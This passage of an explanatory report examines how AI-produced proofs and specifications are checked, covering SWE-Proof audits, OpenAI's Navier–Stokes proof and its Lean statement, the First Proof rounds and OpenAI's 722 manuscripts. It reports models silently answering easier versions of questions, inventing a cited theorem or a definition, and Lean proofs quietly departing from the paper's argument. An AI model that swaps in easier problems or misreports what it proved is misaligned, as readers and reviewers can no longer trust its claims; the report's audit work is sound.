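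Running one model twice gives even less independence. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write formal specifications for the same 500 programming tasks in four separate runs. AI auditors judged the specifications, and on average about half passed. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally hard, roughly 30 tasks would have passed every time and 32 would have failed every time. Instead, 118 passed every time and 139 failed every time. Their counts imply that if one run failed a task, another failed it about 73% of the time, though not necessarily through the same mistake.

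Pairing a person with a model doesn't guarantee independence either. Zhao and colleagues rechecked 150 Lean statements that experts had accepted as faithful. Under a stricter standard, they reclassified 56 as unfaithful, and a language model asked to apply that standard had accepted 48 of the 56. Many of these were disagreements about the standard, since 36 of the statements were equivalent to the source by some argument, but eight were not equivalent. One of the eight concerned two permutations σ and τ that move no element in common and whose product is the identity. The Lean version required every element to be moved by exactly one of them. But two permutations whose product is the identity move the same elements, so no such pair satisfies the Lean conditions and the theorem is vacuous.

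Two authors can make the same error because they work from the same material. Both use Mathlib, so both can misunderstand one of its conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 0 − 1 equals 0, and two authors might each write n − 1 without considering n = 0. Both also start from the same source. Erdős misstated problem 75 in the 1995 paper that Bloom copied, so two careful authors would have formalized the same wrong problem and agreed. The comparison reveals an error in the source only if one author silently repairs it and the other does not. With the thresholds theorem from the *Annals*, a specialist might have added the condition that keeps the logarithm from being zero, while a literal translator left it out.

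A reference written by someone else can also contain errors. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 (31.8%) of the 371 reference statements in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark. A translation that repeats such a mistake passes every equivalence test.

### SWE-Proof: one audit of frozen and solver-written specifications

Software allows a more direct comparison between a specification fixed in advance and one written by the answering system. Ma and colleagues started from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with a known fix and hidden tests. They used language models to write a formal specification for every task and a program that provably satisfies it.

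One report is about a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification requires the computed box to contain every point of the plot and to have at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning an enormous box.

To audit a specification, language models try to break it. They can write a wrong program and ask a verifier whether it satisfies the specification. They also look for required behaviour that the specification leaves out. The table gives the results for Nagini, a verifier for Python:

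| Who wrote the specification | What the writer could see | Share the audit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Construction pipeline, before the test | Report, code, known fix and hidden tests | Close to 0% |
| Solver, asked only for a specification | Report and code | 49% to 52% over four runs |
| Solver, asked for a specification and a fix | Report and code | 63.6% |

With two other verifiers, the audit rejected about 40% of the specifications from solvers who wrote only a specification. For solvers who also wrote a fix, the rejection rates reported with those verifiers work out to a little over half.

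When a solver's specification was faulty, it was usually incomplete. It described some of the affected functions correctly but left other required behaviour unconstrained, so a program could satisfy it without fixing the reported problem. The solver's own proof cannot reveal this gap, which resembles a weakened conclusion in a formal statement.

The audit's verdicts also correlated with the results of hidden tests, which the auditors could not see. The audit rejected 94.9% of the specifications accompanying solvers' fixes that failed those tests, compared with 58.1% when the fixes passed.

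Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the problems without a formal specification and about the same share when it wrote its own. With the frozen specification, it fixed 94% to 96%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone helped less than the full specification. The solvers could have weakened the frozen specification until their programs satisfied it, but they almost never did, and at least 99.9% of its clauses survived in each of four runs.

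The gap between rejection rates of near zero and half or more overstates the benefit of separation, because the pipeline revised each frozen specification until it passed the audit, which guaranteed a rate near zero. The pipeline's specification writers had also seen the known fix and the hidden tests, while the solvers had not. In one report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the reporter proposed limiting certain thresholds to at most 1, but the actual fix set the leading threshold to infinity, and a hidden test required that value. A solver who followed the report would have written a specification that contradicted the test.

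The two groups of solver-written specifications also had different auditors. A stronger model audited those written alongside a fix and ran more checks on each, so some of the rise from about 50% to 63.6% may come from stricter auditing. All the auditors were language models, and Ma and colleagues inspected only some of the frozen specifications by hand, so a misreading shared by the writers and the auditors could have gone unnoticed.

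Language models wrote the specifications in every group, so the experiment does not compare human and AI authors. A fairer test of separation would give an independent writer and a solver the same report and code, let neither revise after the audit, and have the same auditors judge both specifications without knowing who wrote each.

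## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the official problem text

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description. OpenAI announced an AI system's proof 26 years later, in September 2026, so nobody could have shaped the description to fit the proof. Several specialists still objected that the proof answered a different question from the one they cared about.

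### Fefferman's four alternatives

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water:

∂v/∂t + (v · ∇)v = νΔv − ∇p + f and ∇ · v = 0.

Here v is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, a friction that evens out differences in speed, and f is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The equation ∇ · v = 0 means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

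Fefferman offered four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, the Lean version in the Formal Conjectures library, keeps his labels:

| Alternative | Space | Outside force | What the solver has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
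| B | Repeats at distance 1 in each direction | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | Repeats at distance 1 in each direction | Allowed | For some starting flow and some force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

Further conditions prevent a solver from pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The force must be smooth at all times, including the moment of blow-up. In C, the force and all its derivatives must also fade faster than any inverse power of distance and time. In D, the force must repeat in space and fade with time. In A and C, a solution counts only if its kinetic energy stays bounded.

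A and C can both be true, in which case a fluid would blow up only under a suitable outside force. If A is false, though, C must be true, because a force of zero satisfies all the conditions on f. A Lean theorem that merely states "A or C" would therefore follow from logic alone, so a useful challenge file has to specify which alternative the solver must prove.

### The proof of C and D

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had proved C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The successful group, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, found a proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on a Lean version. Neither the agents nor the researchers could change Fefferman's text, but under its terms they could choose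 whichever alternative was easiest to prove.

Finding a force that makes a fluid blow up is easy if the force need not be smooth. Anyone can choose an incompressible flow that blows up and rearrange the equation to calculate the force that would produce it:

f = ∂v/∂t + (v · ∇)v − νΔv + ∇p.

The terms on the right become infinite along with the flow, so the force f normally does too. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which these terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. Their flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. Its fast central region shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite.

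One such flow does not establish C by itself, because a different flow with the same start and force might stay smooth. The proof must also show that the solution is unique.

The fluid in OpenAI's example begins at rest and would stay at rest forever without the force, so the example has no bearing on A. OpenAI named the force and the two alternatives in its account of the result. But the announcement's opening paragraph says only that the equations "can develop a singularity in finite time", and a reader who stopped there could think the proof covers fluids without an outside force.

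OpenAI also wrote that it did not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated this as the clearest available sign of how OpenAI judged its result against the formal criteria. This is weak evidence, because Fefferman's text plainly permits the force and OpenAI gave no reason for its decision. OpenAI was also in a public dispute over credit with two mathematicians who had been working on closely related problems.

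### Whether the force belongs in the question

Fefferman had no objection to the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, he said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". He called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story because they had developed the proof's method of forcing a blow-up. Córdoba argues that the force is physically justified because every fluid we know of is under some outside force.

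Most specialists had nevertheless left f out of the equations. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that they assumed any blow-up would happen with or without f. While they believed this, they had no reason to object to C and D, and the difference between the official text and the question they had in mind seemed unimportant.

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett describes the result as a loophole in the framing of the question. He quotes Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, who accepts that OpenAI settled the Clay problem but says "the most important problem is unsolved". Silvestre and others want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. They learn much less about this from a blow-up caused by an outside force designed to produce it.

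Fefferman's explanation of a different condition supports this view. The official problem has no boundaries, although mathematicians had earlier found blow-ups in a cylinder for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that a boundary could be responsible for the blow-up, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". One can make the same argument against a contrived force. The counterargument is that OpenAI's force stays finite and smooth while the speed becomes infinite, so the fluid's own motion must still produce most of the increase in speed.

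Howlett reports that on 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Their result covers only this method, so it does not prove A, and somebody may still find an unforced blow-up another way. But if they are right, nobody can extend OpenAI's proof to the unforced problem by gradually weakening the force.

C and D are part of the official text, so OpenAI's agents did not substitute an easier question. Whether that text was a faulty specification depends on whose question one takes it to express. Fefferman, who wrote it, accepts the answer, but many of the specialists who worked on the problem had a narrower question in mind. The easy version of Erdős problem 124 follows from a short argument, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars to compute, according to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team.

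If the Clay Institute removed C and D now, it would be changing the specification after OpenAI had produced its answer. Posing a separate problem about unforced fluids would be cleaner, because OpenAI's result would keep its status and the open question would have its own text.

### The origin of the Lean statement

The official text is in English, so somebody had to translate C and D into Lean before the kernel could check a proof. Formal Conjectures had Lean versions of all four alternatives by May 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's proof. OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-6 Astra did the formalization but does not say who wrote the statement. The front page of OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes C and D in a sentence each and links to separate instructions for running Comparator. It does not mention Formal Conjectures or name an author for the statement.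 So neither page shows whether OpenAI checked its proof against the earlier version or its own.

The answer matters because a single missing condition can make C easy. The repository's one-sentence summary of C, for example, mentions smooth forcing but omits the condition that the force must fade with distance. This is a natural omission in a summary, but a Lean statement with the same gap would be nearly worthless. Take the force

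f(x) = (−x₂, x₁, 0),

which is smooth and stirs all of space around an axis. Pressure cannot balance a stirring force, so the fluid would start to turn everywhere. That would take infinite energy, and therefore no solution with bounded energy exists. A prover could establish this version of C with a short argument.

Google DeepMind's version requires the force to fade and links each Lean condition to a numbered condition in Fefferman's text. It also includes a correction that the Clay Institute appended to its description, which requires the pressure in B and D to repeat in space. Without that requirement, the same starting state and force would allow many different flows. For example, the whole fluid could start from rest and move at any speed g(t) with no outside force, because v = (g(t), 0, 0) and p = −g′(t)x₁ satisfy the equations. The velocity repeats in space because it is the same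 everywhere, but the pressure doesn't repeat because it varies linearly with x₁.

Lean's conventions need similar care. If a velocity field has no derivative at some point, Lean sets its divergence there, ∇ · v, to 0 by default. A field with sharp breaks could therefore seem to satisfy the condition for an incompressible fluid. Google DeepMind's version prevents this by separately requiring the velocity to be smooth.

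An earlier public translation of the problem into Lean contained a serious error. At the start of the year, Freeman (2026), in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, asked on the Lean community's chat server about someone's claim to have a Lean proof. The proof was supposed to use a Lean statement from a public repository of Millennium Prize Problems. In the discussion, Tomas Skrivan noticed that this statement recorded how long a solution lasts as a real number, but required that number to be infinite for a solution that lasts forever. No real number is infinite, so no such solution could exist.

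The statement also gave the fluid's region a default value. Its author apparently assumed that this fixed the region, but anyone constructing a solution in Lean can override a default. Mirek Olšák set the region to the empty set, where all the equations hold because there are no points where they could fail. This let him extend any solution past the moment when it was supposed to break down. He had now proved both that no flow lasts forever and that no flow breaks down, each in a few lines of Lean. Jason Rute, who took part in the thread, proposed adding a correct statement to Mathlib or Formal Conjectures.

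An auditor can prove in Lean that OpenAI's statement implies Google DeepMind's versions of C and D. OpenAI's proof would then also prove statements that other people had published before the answer existed, so the origin of OpenAI's own statement would be largely irrelevant.

### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

OpenAI released the Lean proof together with a paper in ordinary mathematical prose, and readers could easily assume that Lean had verified the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed in October that the two contain different arguments. They distinguish two tasks that people often call by the same name, autoformalization:

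- **Proving a fixed statement.** Somebody has already translated the theorem into Lean correctly. The AI system uses the written proof as a guide and succeeds if it finds any Lean proof of the theorem.
- **Translating a whole text.** The AI system has to express every definition, lemma and argument in Lean with its original meaning. A different lemma that happens to be true does not count.

A valid Lean proof of a fixed statement does not show that the written proof it was meant to translate is correct. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong at x = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked for this proof in Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned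 a valid proof.

Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns functions F that repeat in two directions, and an operator N that measures how fast such a function changes along a fixed slanted line. It bounds the result of undoing N. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest absolute value of F or of any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are

- **paper:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
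- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂). Ignoring constants, undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by (1 + |k|)ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k is no larger than (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The product of these three factors is (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is finite. The Lean proof assumes m + 5 derivatives, so it has (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ instead of (1 + |k|)⁻³.

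This calculation suggests that the paper's lemma is correct as written, even though the corresponding Lean theorem does not prove it. This gap does not affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own weaker estimate throughout.

A second mismatch is in the part of the proof showing that the solution is unique. The paper bounds the effect of the pressure using the size of a velocity difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The paper cites a published theorem for one step, whereas the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. Bastounis and colleagues used Astra to help find both mismatches, but checking them by hand took a long time. They expect that there are more mismatches.

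They attribute the mismatches to how AI systems write Lean proofs. A system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, but it is not rewarded for preserving the paper's original reasoning. If a step in the paper is wrong or hard to formalize, the system has an incentive to find another way.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error. In early November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is plausible, and it removes any worry about the theorem itself. But in giving this reply, OpenAI also concedes that no machine has checked the proof in the paper, so that proof needs the same refereeing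 as any other.

The paper matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to know why C and D are true or to reuse a lemma, but hardly at all to an auditor who only wants to know whether they are true. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the 166-page paper extremely hard to read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A reader stuck on a step in the paper may look for it in the Lean code and find a different argument there.

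Mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof in early November. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute could not have awarded the prize in 2026 even if OpenAI had wanted it.

### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, all with whole-number coefficients. The textbook picks one of them, pₑ, and defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

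pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivially true if nₑ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such number, and the remark has no meaning.

Lean can hide this problem. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. In Lean, however, the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. A careless translation therefore sets nₑ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

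Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for k ≥ 9, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial on the list whether nₑ exists. This holds even if the algorithm can use an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. With the oracle, one could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking each time whether a search for a solution would ever succeed. This procedure finds nₑ if it exists, but otherwise runs forever without giving an answer. Bastounis and colleagues also construct versions that remain undecidable even with much stronger oracles, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition.

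The theorem rules out any mechanical method that, for every text of this kind, either translates it faithfully or correctly reports that it has no meaning. This holds however capable AI systems become.

The theorem does not prevent an auditor from checking a single statement, because it concerns infinitely many texts at once. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers routinely prove that a particular program does. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, one line of algebra showed that nₑ does not exist.

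The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that sometimes gives no answer, and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy one would have to do so. Another option is to write the hidden assumption into the Lean statement, as in "if some such n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", so that the translator doesn't need to know whether nₑ exists. The textbook takes its existence for granted, so this translation is arguably not perfectly faithful, but a reader can see the assumption.

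The official text of C lists a few explicit conditions on the starting flow, the force and the solution. Someone who knows both Lean and fluid equations can compare each one with the Lean version. The textbook example is still a useful warning about default values. For example, Lean assigns a divergence of 0 where a velocity has no derivative.

For the translation of whole texts, practical failures unrelated to undecidable problems are more persuasive than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks on meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta's paper reported that its system had formalized 56% of the target statements in that book, but McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error.

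### The Yang–Mills claim

On 26 October OpenAI claimed a result on another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a sound mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI said its model had proved the first part, existence. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. An independent Lean statement would be especially valuable here, but much harder to write than C or D. The Navier–Stokes statement needs only velocities, forces and derivatives, whereas for Yang–Mills somebody must first define in Lean what it means for a quantum field theory to exist. Mathematicians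 have proposed more than one set of axioms for this, and a theory could satisfy a weak definition without being the one physicists use. If OpenAI or its model chose the definition after finding the proof, the kernel's acceptance of that proof would be little evidence that the intended question had been answered. In early November the proof was still secret, so outsiders could check neither the argument nor its definition of existence.

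## Who chose the questions in First Proof and in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Clay Institute published its problems long before any AI system could attempt them, but most questions in research mathematics have no official text. They come up during somebody's work, and few people read them. When a company announces that its AI system has answered such questions, an auditor needs to know who chose them, who worded them and how many others the system failed to answer.

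In First Proof, a 2026 project, mathematicians posed questions from their own unpublished research and withheld their proofs until AI systems had tried to answer. That October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal evaluation. Outsiders did not learn how many problems the company had tried until they saw the successes.

### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions in early February that they had already solved. Each proof was about five pages or less and had never appeared online. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate results the mathematicians needed for larger papers. They had tried about 20 candidates on AI systems and kept a question only if a system could restate it in its own words from a one-page description. This removes some unclear wording, but a system can still misread a question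 that it restates fluently.

On 5 February the team posted its encrypted solutions, and on 13 February it released the readable versions. Nobody can read an encrypted file without its key, but anyone who saved a copy can later check that the released text matches it. The encrypted proofs therefore recorded how each author understood the question before any outside answers arrived, so an author could not switch to another reading unnoticed after seeing someone else's answer.

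The questions and answers were not completely secret. The team had exposed the questions to commercial systems in preliminary tests, and by its reading of the terms of service, Google keeps such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. A short sketch of the answer to question 1 was also on its author's homepage, and one model cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof.

For about a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, with no rules or official grading. In their own tests, Abouzaid and colleagues saw models change two of the questions. Question 2 is whether a single function W works for every member π of an infinite family. In some attempts, the model built a different W for each π. Paul Nelson, who posed the question, notes that this version is much easier and has a well-known solution. The model's output sometimes, but not always, included an acknowledgment that it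 had solved a weaker problem.

Question 3 asks for a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its states are the rearrangements of a list of numbers, and in the long run it must spend a prescribed share of its time s(μ) in each state μ. A standard recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, achieves this for any prescribed shares. From state μ it proposes another state ν, with the same probability as it would propose μ from ν, and accepts the move with probability min(1, s(ν)/s(μ)). The flow from μ to ν is then proportional to

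s(μ) · min(1, s(ν)/s(μ)) = min(s(μ), s(ν)).

This is the same in both directions, so the shares stay constant. We learn nothing about these shares from the recipe, because they are already built into its rules. Lauren Williams, who posed the question, foresaw this and prohibited describing the rules with the polynomials that define s. Some models then replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which arguably obeys her wording but defeats its purpose. Others answered a related question about simpler polynomials, which a published paper had already settled.

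OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had at first believed its answer to question 2 was probably right, but had concluded it was wrong after reading the project's official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI did not say where the argument failed, so the mistake may or may not have been the one Nelson described. It still thought at least five other answers had a high chance of being correct. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to the model, and for some questions they had chosen the best of several attempts, so the first round could not show what the model could do alone.

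### Four systems and thirty referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organizers ran every system themselves. The mathematicians who contributed the ten new problems supplied proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert checked each proof. Contributors could discuss a candidate problem with an AI system only if the provider stored nothing. They also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September.

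Before the tests, each contributor wrote a statement about the novelty, strategy and difficulty of the proof, so nobody could later decide that a problem had been easy because an AI system had solved it. The difficulty estimates were poor predictors of how the systems performed. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on problem 6, but two systems solved it essentially without flaws. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks of part-time work for problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it.

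The organizers gave each system all ten problems at once and allowed it 24 hours with no further human input. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Three of the four systems were harnesses from academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and combines or checks its output. The fourth system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

Thirty specialists reviewed 39 submissions; a technical fault kept one system from producing anything on problem 6. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each submission to two or three referees. A submission passed if its final verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". When referees hesitated between minor and major revisions over a mathematical gap, the organizers asked them whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to repair it without a second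 check. Bad writing and missing citations could not lower the verdict on a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions".

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich, Aarhus University) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
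| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Across the four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, and the best system passed six. Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed. These rates don't apply to research lemmas in general, because the organizers had picked problems that several AI models could not solve in half an hour. The organizers published the 22 failures along with the successes, so readers can calculate any of these rates. OpenAI and Anthropic had donated to the project, but the organizers don't use donations from AI companies to pay the people who run it.

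### How referees judge an answer to another question

Several submissions changed the question, and referees rejected the clear cases. On problem 4, the UCLA system proved a different, weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived its answer to the same problem in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. That paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On problem 10, which concerns a property called proper proximality, Momus made up a definition and therefore worked on an unrelated problem. If the statements had been in Lean, Comparator would have caught the changed theorem and the changed definition automatically.

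Human referees can also accept an answer that Comparator would reject. One submission on problem 7 used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees assumed it meant the condition in the problem statement, and under that reading the proof was correct. This is a reasonable way to read a badly written proof, but it means the referees supplied part of the specification.

Problem 3 shows how much can depend on their judgement. Let w₁, …, wₘ be non-negative weights that add up to 1, and let v₁, …, vₘ be independent random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which p the inequality

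Pr(w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p) ≥ p

holds whatever the weights. Two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, since both variables must then equal 1, which has probability p², and p² < p. Three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. At least two of the variables must equal 1, and the probability of this, 3p² − 2p³, is less than p.

The hard part is the range up to 1/3, where the inequality might always hold. Milojević and Sudakov could prove it only for p ≤ 10⁻⁴⁶, and they think that proving it up to 1/3 may be as hard as fully solving an almost 40-year-old conjecture. ProofCouncil ruled out the same values as above and proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k ≥ 6. The second family seems to be new and includes values that the human proof does not reach, such as 2/7. However, ProofCouncil's answer omits almost every value below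 10⁻⁴⁶.

All three referees recommended minor revisions. The mathematics is correct and partly original, so the grade is defensible, but neither ProofCouncil nor the people who wrote the problem had answered the question as worded. No other system passed problem 3, so under a strict reading the number of problems passed by at least one system would be six instead of seven. Adamczewski and Bloom consider this kind of grading more nuanced than a yes-or-no check but also subjective, and note that experts must repeat the work for every new system.

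### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released its manuscripts on 6 October. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an unreleased model was given roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough as 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 "result families". The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

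The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human would receive "an instant Fields Medal" for the zeta result.

The figure of 4,000 gives the number of attempts, which earlier announcements had left out. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical results in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company had not revealed how many problems it had tried without success. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an overview of the debate, reduces claims about AI's abilities to a template in which AI tools solve "some" research problems at some expense, with some human supervision and some success rate. A list of successes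 omits most of these details, but the October release included the number of attempts and estimates of the cost.

Even so, these numbers don't give a success rate. The 372 families and 722 manuscripts equal about 9% and 18% of the 4,000 problems, but one problem may have led to several manuscripts, and OpenAI left out solutions it considered insignificant. If the 4,000 also included several versions of the same question, as the 353 Erdős statements did for AlphaProof Nexus, the model could have failed on the main version and succeeded on an easier one. Mathematicians could check this if OpenAI published the failed attempts with the exact wording of each problem.

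A list published in advance, like the one for FrontierMath Erdős, would be better still. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes a related approach by testing language models on randomly sampled conjectures by human mathematicians, so a model's developer has no influence over which problems count.

OpenAI also withheld the prompts, so outsiders cannot see who wrote each question. An employee could have copied it from a paper, or the model could have reworded it or posed it itself. This hardly matters for the Unique Games Conjecture, since anyone can compare the theorem with the published conjecture, or for the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős that the release settled, since Bloom had selected them in August for a separate benchmark. But if a question first appears in the manuscript that answers it, readers cannot tell whether anybody wanted the answer or whether the model had failed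 at something harder and kept what it could prove.

### Checking the manuscripts

Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 of the results had Lean proofs, or about 42% if each manuscript has one main result. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. The article also says that researchers reported finding meaningless explanations and results that others had already published. OpenAI's public change log recorded several retractions and corrections within about a week.

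In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) summarize 18 assessments of the ten August results from their own review project. They found no confirmed error of substance in any main result, but one reviewer wanted major revisions to a proof whose analytic steps were too compressed to check. At 1.8 assessments per result, auditing 372 result families would take about 670 assessments.

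For each result, the audit compares the statement in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. In August, people had prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model had then written the Lean versions. Because the Lean statements came after the proofs and from the same system, somebody had to compare them with the manuscripts.

Auditors can also change the question. An early review of one chapter reported an apparent error in a condition about the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol, which changed "failure" to "success". The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to OpenAI's manuscript, so the project withdrew it.

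### What the advisory group recommended

In September, after criticism of its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI helped set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Mediafax's *OpenAI formează un grup consultativ pentru matematică* lists nine initial members, including Martin Hairer and Nikhil Srivastava, who both helped create First Proof. OpenAI does not pay the group's members, and they may publish their advice.

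The group's first recommendation was that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models at all. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the group's concern that companies with private models could get ahead of the rest of the field and create a two-tier system. The recommendation would also help auditors, because anyone can rerun a public model on a reworded question.

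OpenAI published the results of its internal model anyway. It could not have followed the advice completely, since the model had already solved more than 100 open problems before the company announced the group. But it also ignored easy recommendations to name the model and publish the prompts. It released rules for revising and citing the papers, along with summaries of some of the model's reasoning. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

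Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, declared that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Taken literally, this is wrong for the published conjectures, which mathematicians had posed. The association's objection to releasing over 700 files at once is stronger, because other people have to work out what each manuscript proves and whether it is right.

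### When the statement is the discovery

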